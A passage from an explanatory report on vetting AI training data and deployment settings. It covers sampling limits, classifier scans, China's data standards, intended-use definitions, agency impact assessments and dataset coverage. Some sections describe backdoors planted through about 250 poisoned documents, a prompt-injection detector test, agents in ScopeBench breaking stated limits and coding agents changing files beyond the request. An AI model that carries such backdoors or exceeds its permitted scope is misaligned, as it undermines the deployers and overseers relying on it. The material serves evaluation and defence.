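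If all 4,000 sampled documents are clean, the limit on the fault rate is 3/4,000, or 0.075%. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, about the size of the Olmo team's web pool after it removed duplicates, that still allows up to 7.5 million faulty ones. The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus, so a clean sample of 4,000 gives the same limit for a corpus of a million documents, which could then contain at most 750 faulty ones.

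The limit applies to the corpus as a whole. If the reviewer drew the 4,000 documents evenly from 100 sources, each source would contribute 40, and about 7% of any one source's documents could be faulty even though the reviewer found no faults in those 40.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a trial detected no harm, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a reviewer notices only half of the faulty documents they read, the limit for 4,000 clean documents doubles to 0.15%. If they can't recognise the fault at all, as with number sequences that carry a preference for owls, a clean sample gives no limit, however large it is.

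Sampling also works badly for very rare faults. In the poisoning experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor. If that many were hidden among 10 billion, a random sample of one million would include any given document with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The chance of including at least one of the 250 would be 1 − 0.9999^250, or about 2.5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 120 million documents. At a minute each, reading them would take one person about 1,000 working years, and that person could still miss the planted documents.

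### The cost of scanning everything

People have to sample because they cannot check every document. At three-quarters of a word per token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year reads 30 million words, so the corpus would take about 375,000 person-years to read.

Checking data with software is much cheaper. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) compares two classifiers for judging the quality of web pages. One is built on a language model and would need about 6,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor) for 15 trillion tokens, less than half a percent of the processor time that went into Olmo 3's larger model. The other, fastText, scores short runs of words and needs no graphics processors. Searching for keywords first, as O'Brien's team did, would reduce the work further.

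These classifiers usually label a document for one property, but a language model can label it for several. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes how the company Essential AI used one to label 23.6 billion web documents. A model with 32 billion parameters first labelled about 100 million documents in categories such as subject, type of page and technical correctness. The team then trained a model with half a billion parameters to imitate those labels and ran it on the whole corpus. The smaller model was 50 times as fast, so 512 processors finished the job in about a week instead of about a year. Its size accounted for only a 3.6-fold gain, and cutting the average output from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster.

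Other teams have used larger labelling models or considered commercial ones. *propella-1* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that records 18 properties of each document. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project to train models only on what primary-school children learn, estimates the price of labelling FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with Google's Gemini Flash. The project instead had a language model label a subset and trained cheaper classifiers on those labels.

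| Method | Amount of text | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| People reading | 15 trillion tokens | 375,000 person-years |
| fastText | 15 trillion tokens | 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors |
| Classifier built on a language model | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 GPU-hours |
| Language model, half a billion parameters, 12 labels | 24 trillion tokens | 90,000 GPU-hours |
| Language model, 4 billion parameters, 18 labels | 500 million documents | 14,000 GPU-hours |
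| Language model, 32 billion parameters | 24 trillion tokens | 4.7 million GPU-hours (calculated from its speed) |
| Commercial language model | FineWeb-Edu, about 1.3 trillion tokens | $46 million |

The last figure is about 17 times what it cost to train Olmo 3's larger model. For most developers, the realistic choice is to have a large model label a sample and a small model label the rest.

The small model may be much worse at some tasks than its average suggests. Essential AI measured agreement with two leading models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On randomly chosen pages, the small model averaged 0.71 against 0.74 for its teacher. But on spotting text the crawler had garbled, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.27. None of the 12 categories is about harm, so the project shows what labelling a whole corpus requires but gives no evidence of how well such a small model would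 find dangerous documents.

### False alarms in a full scan

Scanning 10 billion documents with a classifier that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones produces 10 million false alarms. Even if the classifier also caught all 250 planted documents, only one flagged document in 40,000 would be a planted one. Annotators in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) took a median of 57 seconds to label a user's prompt. At that pace, reviewing 10 million flags would take about 80 person-years, and web pages are usually longer than prompts.

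Classifiers can be far less precise than that in practice. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over 1.15 trillion tokens from Olmo 3's training mix, which took 579 GPU-hours. The classifier scored documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe) and gave 1% of them a 5. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore 975 of those, and it agreed on only 2.7%. It judged 61% to be benign. The classifier's typical mistakes included safety data sheets, source code and domain ownership records.

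Deleting only the documents that scored 5 would leave some of the worst material in place. Of 1,000 documents that the classifier scored 3 or 4, Claude rated three as severe. That is a tiny share, but the corpus has nearly four times as many documents with those scores as with a 5. By a rough calculation from these figures, documents scored 3 or 4 would make up over a quarter of the severe documents in the flagged set. The audit also did not measure harm among the 95% of documents that scored below 3, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

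Low precision did little damage in one project because it added a short moral reflection to each flagged document instead of deleting it. A false alarm only gave a harmless page an unnecessary comment.

### Measuring recall with planted items

A tester can measure a filter's recall by planting known faulty items in the corpus, running the filter and counting how many it catches. This avoids searching billions of unflagged documents for misses. By the rule of three, if the filter catches all of 300 planted items, its miss rate for items of that kind is probably below 1%. Catching all of 30 would only show that the rate is below about 10%.

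Filters can differ greatly in how much poisoned data they catch. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares methods for removing poisoned examples from training data that combines images and text, using 19 corpora with known poison in them. The paper's own filter caught 98.4% of the poison on average, while three existing ones caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. Someone who ran the weakest filter on real data, without planting known poison to test it, could easily take a lack of detections to mean the data was clean. The best filter also wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean examples. At that rate, it would discard about 540 million of 10 billion clean examples.

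A tester therefore has to report recall together with the amount of data flagged. Essential AI did this with 16,199 documents in its crawl from mathematics sites that people had vetted. The 32-billion-parameter model's "mathematics" label recovered 98% of them while selecting 0.5% of the crawl sample. A simple fastText classifier had to select nearly half of the sample to match that recall. *LittleLearner* reports a similar trade-off for texts of known school level. Its filter kept out almost everything too advanced but also threw away 58 to 65% of the suitable texts.

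Planted examples that are too easy to find make a filter look better than it is. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a detector for malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. The detector caught 99.9% of the examples labelled synthetic but only 86.2% of the original ones. It also wrongly flagged about 20% of original harmless texts, compared with 3% of those the dataset's makers had put inside a standard wrapper. The overall figures of 94.8% recall and 11.7% false alarms therefore depended heavily on the mix of examples. Anthropic had a related problem when the classifier that did best on synthetic documents did worse on the real corpus.

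The clean documents in such a test need equal care. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) takes text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted documents, and runs it through the filters that developers use to prepare web data. Most of this text is written like technical documentation, so the researchers compared it with 2,000 genuine technical documents of similar length. Otherwise, a filter that rejected all technical writing would have seemed to detect poison. They also sampled raw web data, because documents from a finished corpus have already passed through filters and would make false alarms look rarer than they are.

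A tester should keep a list of the planted items and remove them before training. Minder and colleagues added 60,000 documents to their corpus for experiments, some on backdoors, that they later dropped. They released the data with the documents still in it, but disclosed this and published the list of conditions.

### China's numerical rules

China has set official numbers for how much checking is enough. They appear in the State Administration for Market Regulation's (SAMR) *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) and a companion standard, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652-2025). Companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the first standard. Both took effect on 1 November 2025.

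Developers must filter all their training data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates. An assessor then applies tests such as these:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the developer's checks on each source | 10% of the records | Developer rejected every source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
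| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks |
| Origin of data the developer collected itself | 1,000 items | A collection record for every item |
| Personal information | 4,000 items | Consent or another legal basis in every case |

"Illegal and unhealthy" content covers 29 risks in four groups. The first group includes political speech, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, along with terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and violations of individual rights such as privacy. The keyword list needs at least 200 entries for each risk in the first group and at least 100 for each kind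 of discrimination. Because the risks include political speech, a corpus could fail over news reports and opinions that are lawful in most other countries. Anyone borrowing these rules would want to separate the sampling procedure from the list of what to look for.

The 4,000-item test has a reasonable sample size but a lenient pass mark. A corpus passes with 160 faulty items, or 4% of the sample. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, that rate means 400 million faulty ones, and allowing for sampling error the true number could be about 450 million. If the standard had required a clean sample, the same amount of reading could have supported a limit of 7.5 million faulty documents.

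The 10% scan is far larger, at a billion documents, but it counts only what the software flags. If the software catches half of the faulty documents and raises no false alarms, a corpus with 4% faulty documents will appear to have 2% and just pass. A developer who filters the data and then checks it with the same classifier will get a nearly perfect score, however many faulty documents the classifier misses. GB/T 45652 has assessors check that filters are effective, but it sets no minimum recall and does not mention planted items.

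Neither test would do much to detect poisoning. The 4,000-item sample has about a 0.01% chance of containing any of 250 planted documents. The 10% scan would include about 25 of them, but keywords for subversion or obscenity wouldn't pick them out, and 25 documents in a billion are too few to affect the pass rate. GB/T 45652 recommends looking for poisoned data but makes this an optional part of the assessment. GB/T 45654 requires developers to regularly inspect the model itself for backdoors, which is probably more promising.

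GB/T 45652 also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, so there can be at most 100 sources of Chinese text, for example. Under GB/T 45654, a source can be a single web domain or an entire open dataset. A developer who counted each domain as a source could hardly use a web crawl. One who counted the whole crawl as a single source could comply, but the 5% limit would then apply to the average across the crawl, so a site made up entirely of prohibited material could get through.

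The rule on personal information is much stricter. If 1% of documents contained personal information without consent or another legal basis, the chance of drawing 4,000 acceptable ones would be practically zero. Many web corpora would presumably fail an honest test unless the other legal grounds are broad. In a note on SAMR's standard, its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

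The regulators did increase at least one sample size. The 2024 draft of GB/T 45652, SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), set the sample for assessors' checks of source information at 100 items from each type of source. The final version sets it at 1,000, which lowers the upper limit on the error rate after a clean result from about 3% to 0.3%.

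### Choosing a check for each kind of fault

Sampling is enough for faults that matter mainly when they are common, such as spam, machine-generated pages or missing licence information. A reviewer who can recognise such a fault can tell from a few thousand documents whether it affects 5% of the corpus or 0.1%. The developer should draw a separate sample from any source that matters on its own.

A full scan is necessary when even one item matters and software can recognise it, as with known abuse images, working keys, passports and copied test questions. A random sample of a million links from LAION-5B would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the 2,236 links that LAION later removed. Documents on weapons also need a full scan, but a classifier will miss some, so the developer needs to plant test documents in the data to estimate how many.

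Some faults escape both sampling and classifiers because they cannot be detected in any single document. They include subliminal traits, backdoors with an unfamiliar trigger, and individually harmless papers that together teach something dangerous. A larger sample or a faster classifier would not catch these. The developer would do better to restrict who can add data, keep provenance records for synthetic data, and test doubtful sources on small models.

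## Stating where a tool is meant to operate

Somebody has to write down where a tool is meant to operate before a checker can catch a mismatch such as the adults-only dosing assistant on a children's ward. Regulators and engineers do this in several ways, which differ in what they include.

To compare them, suppose a company builds a triage assistant for hospital emergency departments. A nurse types in a new patient's symptoms and vital signs, and the assistant suggests how urgently a doctor should see the patient, on a scale from one to five.

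### How regulators and engineers describe a context

Under the EU's AI Act, a tool's *intended purpose* is the use its provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's advertising helps define this purpose, along with the instructions and technical documents, so a company can't easily promote the assistant for children and disclaim that use in the manual. The Act also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. For example, on a crowded night, a nurse might accept every suggestion without examining anyone, or a receptionist might run the assistant because no nurse is free. The provider of a high-risk system has to assess the risks of both the intended purpose and such misuse.

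To the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a medical device's *intended use* is the purpose its maker has in mind, which the agency can infer from labels, advertising and other evidence. *Context of use* is more specific. In draft guidance on AI in drug applications, the FDA uses the term for a model's role in answering a particular question, including whether other evidence will also inform the answer. A triage score needs stronger support when it alone decides who waits than when a nurse weighs it against an examination.

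Makers of self-driving cars specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which they designed the car to drive itself, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather. Software can check the conditions during the journey and stop the car if they no longer hold. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to robots and other systems run by language models, adding authorisation rules and social norms to the physical conditions. In the paper's example, a carer sends a robot to check on people in three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to another is dim but still within the domain if the robot moves slowly.

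Software engineers use an *operational profile*, which lists the demands a program will face and the probability of each. A design domain doesn't include these probabilities. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a list of possible driving scenarios is not enough to estimate how reliable a car will be.

In 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained machine-learning model. The intended-use section lists the model's main uses, main users and out-of-scope uses. Their sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs includes uses such as finding smiling pictures, but excludes judging emotions because the people who labelled the training images had recorded only what the faces looked like.

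| Notion | Contents for the triage assistant | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose (EU) | Suggesting urgency for adults arriving at an emergency department, for a nurse to confirm | How often each kind of patient arrives |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse (EU) | Nurses accepting suggestions without an examination; receptionists using the tool | Misuse that nobody predicted |
| Intended use (FDA) | Helping nurses rank adult patients by urgency | How much the nurse relies on the score |
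| Context of use (FDA) | The score decides who waits only in combination with the nurse's examination | The mix of patients |
| Operational design domain | Patients over 18, notes in English, vital signs less than 30 minutes old, a nurse on duty | Frequencies, and what staff do with the score |
| Operational profile | 12% chest pain, 10% abdominal pain, 0.5% stroke, and so on | Forbidden uses, and how much harm each error does |
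| Model card | Main use: adult triage. Users: trained nurses. Out of scope: children, telephone calls | Any means of enforcement |

A hospital would do best to use a design domain together with a profile, because software can enforce the domain's limits and a tester can draw test cases in the profile's proportions.

### Why frequencies matter

The same model can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, gave several models two reading tests. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly on a yes/no test and 55.2% on a multiple-choice test at high-school level. If a share w of a user's demand resembles the yes/no test and the rest resembles the multiple-choice one, the chance that the model gets the next task right is

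reliability = 0.909w + 0.552(1 − w)

Reliability is 83.8% when yes/no questions are 80% of demand, but 62.3% when they are 20%. If errors are independent, the chance of completing ten tasks without an error is 17% with the easier mix and less than 1% with the harder mix.

The mix can also change which model a buyer should choose. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the two tests, so its reliability is 88.8% with the easier mix and 85.2% with the harder one. GPT-4o is more reliable only if yes/no questions make up more than about 97% of demand. These mixes are invented, and the researchers did not measure real demand either, so the figures show how much the mix can matter but not how reliable either model is for any particular user.

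Faults in ordinary software also matter in proportion to how often people trigger them. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A hospital that tried the triage assistant only on the hardest cases would find faults quickly but would not learn how often its nurses would run into them. To estimate that, it would have to test cases in their usual proportions or reweight the results to match.

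The profile also has to cover how people phrase their requests. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt's format shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. Two nurses could therefore describe the same patient in different words and get different levels of urgency.

A tool that rarely fails can still do serious harm. If strokes made up 0.5% of arrivals, an assistant that misjudged every stroke and nothing else would be 99.5% reliable. A buyer can therefore set a separate limit for serious failures. In Zhao's example, a company accepts a chatbot for billing disputes only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations will end in a serious failure, such as disclosing private account details. By the formula for clean samples, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough, provided they were independent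 and typical and the reviewers recognised every failure. But a sample of 119 typical emergency patients would more likely than not include no strokes, so the hospital would need to test the assistant on stroke patients separately.

### Whether a general-purpose model has a context

A triage assistant has one job, but people use a general chatbot for poems, tax questions and computer code. One could therefore object that a general-purpose model has no intended context to check:

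1. To vet a tool's context before release, somebody has to describe that context before release.
2. The description has to exclude some uses, or a checker has nothing to hold the tool to.
3. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what customers will do with it, so it can't honestly exclude much.
4. Therefore nobody can vet the context of a general-purpose model before release.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because companies that build on a developer's model can also describe the context. A company that builds a triage assistant on somebody else's model knows it is for triage, and can describe the setting before releasing the product. The EU's AI Act divides the duties along these lines. A company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, and the model's developer must tell companies that build on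 the model about its capabilities and limits. Two gaps remain, because the company usually can't inspect the training data, and when a nurse asks an ordinary chatbot about a patient, there is no such company to describe the setting.

The AI Now Institute's proposed licences for approved uses would make the third premise false. A developer that has never tested its model on emergency patients could ban its use for triage, though enforcing the ban would depend partly on whether the model refuses triage requests.

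A developer could instead reject the second premise and treat the context as a measured distribution of uses. This distribution, called an operational profile, can weight the tests without excluding anything. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest two data sources, OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT and Clio, a system that gathers statistics on AI use while protecting privacy. Developers can also replay past conversations through a new model, a method called deployment simulation. But records of past use are incomplete and can't include tasks that earlier models were unable to do. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles when nobody can defend exact frequencies.

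The objection therefore has some force against a chatbot that anyone can use for anything, especially when a new model can do new things, but much less against a product built for one job, as long as its model does only that job.

### Whether models keep to an assigned purpose

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested this by turning each model they studied into 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each assistant had standing instructions listing what it should and should not answer. Each received 50 questions within its job and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also had another model rewrite each exam question to look as if it belonged to the job.

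The overall score combines the percentage of on-topic questions the model accepts with the average of its two refusal rates for off-topic questions, as F1 combines precision and recall. A model that refuses everything scores zero.

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
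| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 100% | 25% | 2% | 24 |

The best commercial models of 2025 mostly stayed within their assigned tasks, but cheaper and open-weight models, which are tempting choices for a simple assistant, often did not. Answering one off-topic question also made a model more likely to answer others. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53% after it had answered one disguised off-topic question.

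A short reminder helped some models a lot. Lei and colleagues added a line after the user's message telling the model to forget the text above and follow its standing instructions. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions instead of 4%, and still accepted nearly all on-topic ones. But the reminder also cut the share of on-topic questions that Gemma-3 (27B) accepted from 74% to 37%, so a deployer would have to test it on the model it uses.

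The exam questions in this test were harmless, and a bank loses very little if its assistant answers them. Lei and colleagues treat such answers as a sign that the assistant is out of its operator's control, which is plausible but indirect. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives a more serious example, in which users ask for a diagnosis from an assistant meant to explain the settings of a clinical research platform. Even a correct diagnosis could break professional or legal rules. A deployer could use a separate detector instead of relying on the assistant to refuse. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) investigates a detector that learns the pattern of a model's internal activity on in-scope requests and looks for requests that depart from it.

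Newer experiments test agents, which act on files and websites as well as answering questions. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports tests of three coding agents on 128 tasks each. With the original requests, Claude Code left changes outside the scope of the request in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. When the researchers added an explicit statement of scope, none of the agents did, and the share of Codex's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 34% to 99%.

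*ScopeBench* (2026) reports much worse results for agents under pressure to reach a goal. Across 30 tasks with stated limits, agents broke the limits in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Automatic checks alone found violations in 4% to 32% of runs, and a judge with the full record of each run found the rest. The two results are compatible if the coding agents had mostly misunderstood what they were allowed to do, while the agents in *ScopeBench* had a reason to break limits they knew about. Writing down the scope fixes misunderstandings, but a deployer also needs to block forbidden actions.

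### Impact assessments in US agencies

Before deploying any "high-impact" AI, US federal agencies must complete an impact assessment that covers both the tool's purpose and its data. The White House Office of Management and Budget set this requirement in an April 2025 memo. The agency must state the tool's intended purpose and its expected benefit compared with how the agency does the job now. It must also summarise the data used to design, train, test and operate the tool, and assess whether that data is fit for the purpose. This check on the data has a parallel in the EU's rules on representative data. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the tool then looks for gaps, and the person accepting the risk signs the assessment.

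An agency that buys access to a commercial model may be unable to see the model's training data. The memo lets such an agency test the tool before deployment by querying the service or by sending the vendor test data and getting the results back. Those tests can show how the tool performs, but the agency still depends on the vendor for its summary of the training data.

AI counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis and risk assessment, so a triage assistant in a veterans' hospital would probably qualify. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in some circumstances. Otherwise, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool.

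FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports about 3,600 government uses of AI, 12% of them high-impact. GovExec (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lack some of the required information on managing risk, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Agencies may have done the checks that are missing from the public record, but outsiders can't confirm it.

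FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found uneven compliance after the deadline. Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had published no update.

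Other agencies reclassified their uses. The Department of Energy decided that its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, were not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. That may be correct, since a general office assistant is rarely used to make decisions about people's rights. But across the government, agencies ruled that 110 uses on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses were not high-impact, and many said the output was not a principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office took a similar view in August 2026, saying that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, although hiring is on OMB's list.

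Under this test, an agency's duties depend on its own account of how heavily its staff rely on the tool. Outsiders can't easily check that account, and it may stop being true as staff get used to the tool. A nurse who examines every patient in the first week may look only at the score by the third month. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

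## Whether the data covers the people and conditions of use

Once somebody has described the setting, a vetter can ask whether the training data covers it. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the people and conditions of a particular context of use, so no dataset is representative in itself. A million records from a children's hospital cover a children's ward well but a nursing home very badly. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, likewise defines coverage relative to a "population of interest".

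A large dataset can still have poor coverage. Ten million more adult prescriptions would not make the dosing assistant any safer for children. The dataset also doesn't need equal numbers from each group, since data that is half men is of little use in a maternity ward. Accurate labels don't make up for having no records of some of the patients the tool will be used for.

### When the mix of users changes

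Distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer used to train and test a tool and the inputs the tool receives in use. Suppose a company trains the triage assistant on records from city hospitals, where 5% of patients are over 80, and sells it to a hospital in a seaside town, where 40% are. The assistant picks the right level of urgency for 94% of younger patients and 70% of those over 80. Weighted by each place's mix of patients, its accuracy is 92.8% in the city and 84.4% in the town. The model is the same in both places, but its error rate more than doubles, from 7.2% to 15.6%.

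The company could have roughly predicted this by reporting its test results by age. A test set of 1,000 city patients would include only about 50 over 80, so the 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and the predicted accuracy in the town could be anywhere from 79% to 90%. Testing 500 patients over 80 would cut the margin for that group to 4 points. A tester should therefore collect more cases from a small group than its share of the data.

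This calculation assumes that the assistant is equally accurate for older patients in both places, which may not be true. If the town's doctors prescribe more drugs that slow the pulse, a normal pulse is less reassuring there than in the city, and the assistant could miss emergencies that it would have caught in the city. Reweighting the city's results would not reveal this, so the company would need cases from the town.

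### Four checks, and how they work on web text

In the simplest check, the vetter divides each group's or condition's share of the training data by its expected share of use. For patients over 80 in the town, the ratio is 0.05/0.40, or one-eighth. The vetter also needs the number of records, because a group can have a ratio of 1 and still have very few. If strokes make up 0.5% of both the data and the arrivals, 10,000 records contain only 50 strokes.

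Counting the people represented is much harder with web text, because most pages carry no information about who wrote them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to work out whether a document's author belongs to a minority. They instead counted dialects and the countries where websites are hosted, which are both rough substitutes.

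A second check measures error rates by group. This is the most direct of the four, since the number of records from a group may not predict how accurate the model is for that group. It also carries over best to language models, because the tester needs questions with known answers in each dialect or language but doesn't need to see the corpus.

The vetter can also compare the training inputs with a sample from the intended setting by mixing equal numbers of both and training a classifier to tell them apart. A classifier that is right about half the time has found no difference. If it is right 95% of the time, the vetter looks at which details it used. This can reveal a condition that nobody thought to count, such as a new blood-pressure monitor that rounds its readings. The test is less useful for a chatbot, because users' requests look nothing like web pages and the classifier would easily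 separate them. A developer would learn more by sampling requests and searching the corpus for text on the same subjects in the same language.

The last check is for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from a tuberculosis clinic, where 80% of patients are ill, and 1,000 from a general hospital, where 5% are. Each place prints its own marker in the corner of the image. A program that used only the marker, calling every clinic patient ill and every hospital patient healthy, would be right 87.5% of the time. It would do as well on test images from the same two places, but would be useless at a third. John Zech and colleagues demonstrated the danger in 2018, when they showed that a neural network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system a chest X-ray came from.

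A tester can find such a shortcut by covering the corner of the image and checking whether the predictions change. Measuring accuracy separately at each hospital also works, because all images from one hospital have the same marker, so the model can't use it to tell ill patients from healthy ones.

A tester can change or remove details in text in a similar way. Dodge and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that put 294,000 questions to a model. One described an Arab student and a Jewish student, both women, and asked which drove badly. The question doesn't contain the answer, so a consistent preference has to come from associations the model has learned. The model's answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". In its pretraining corpus, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York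 Times articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, which suggests the choice of sources matters. The researchers didn't retrain the model on different text, so they haven't shown that the corpus caused the preference.

### Whose English the C4 filters removed

That corpus was C4, a set of 365 million English pages that Google researchers made from a single 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. One filter dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. The filter removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to include a listed word.

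Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups with largely sexual content. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed, and in a small sample of removed pages that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

The researchers then used a program trained on 60 million tweets to estimate each page's dialect. The word filter had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the corpus.

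Dropping the word list would not have solved the problem, however. These figures imply that African American English made up only about 0.11% of pages before that filter, so most of the scarcity has some other cause. The crawl may have collected little of it, or an earlier filter may have removed it by keeping only pages that a program judged at least 99% likely to be English. The dialect program may also have failed to recognise it outside tweets.

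The country counts are similarly uncertain. In a sample of 175,000 pages, just over half came from servers in the United States and about 27 came from servers in Nigeria, or 0.03% of the US count. Many Nigerian sites probably use servers abroad, so Nigeria's true share should be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to reflect the country's tens of millions of English speakers.

### Languages that exist only as labels

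Language labels in multilingual corpora are often wrong, though they should make languages easier to count than dialects. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) recruited 51 volunteers to read up to 100 lines from each of 205 language samples in five public corpora. Less than half of the text was usable in 87 of the samples, and 15 had no usable text. The study deliberately included the smallest languages, so these proportions don't apply to every language in the corpora.

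Much of the text labeled "Shona" in mC4, the multilingual version of C4, was Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. In another corpus, 48 of the 417 language codes were for sign languages, but the text under them was mostly English or Spanish. A vetter who counted only labels would have recorded all these languages as covered.

Averages over a whole corpus had hidden the problem.

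| Corpus | Usable text, counting each language equally | Usable text, weighting languages by size |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% |
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% |
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% |

A random sentence from mC4 has a better than 63% chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, where the text is of nearly perfect quality. A vetter therefore has to sample each language separately to find problems in the smaller ones. This takes little effort, since a volunteer needed between two minutes and two hours to read 100 lines. In one corpus, people who didn't speak a language well still agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was usable.

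Repairing the data was harder. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a better language classifier to the worst samples of CCAligned, the share of correct sentences in the Lingala sample rose from 8% to 80%. But the classifier also discarded half of the correct Lingala sentences and left about 3,000 sentences in total, which is probably too few to build anything useful.

Makers of newer multilingual corpora have adopted some of these lessons. The MADLAD-400 team inspected its 2023 corpus by hand and dropped languages with unusable text, which left 419. FineWeb2, from 2025, covers more than 1,000 languages and adjusts its filters to each one instead of applying rules designed for English. But a corpus can cover many languages and still have very little text in some of them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that mC4 has 2.7 trillion tokens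 of English and 600,000 of Javanese. The Javanese text is about as long as a handful of novels, though the language has tens of millions of speakers.

### ETSI's 18 metrics

ETSI's May 2026 report gives formulas for measuring 18 properties of data quality, including completeness, label quality, anonymity and coverage, and tests them on two public datasets.

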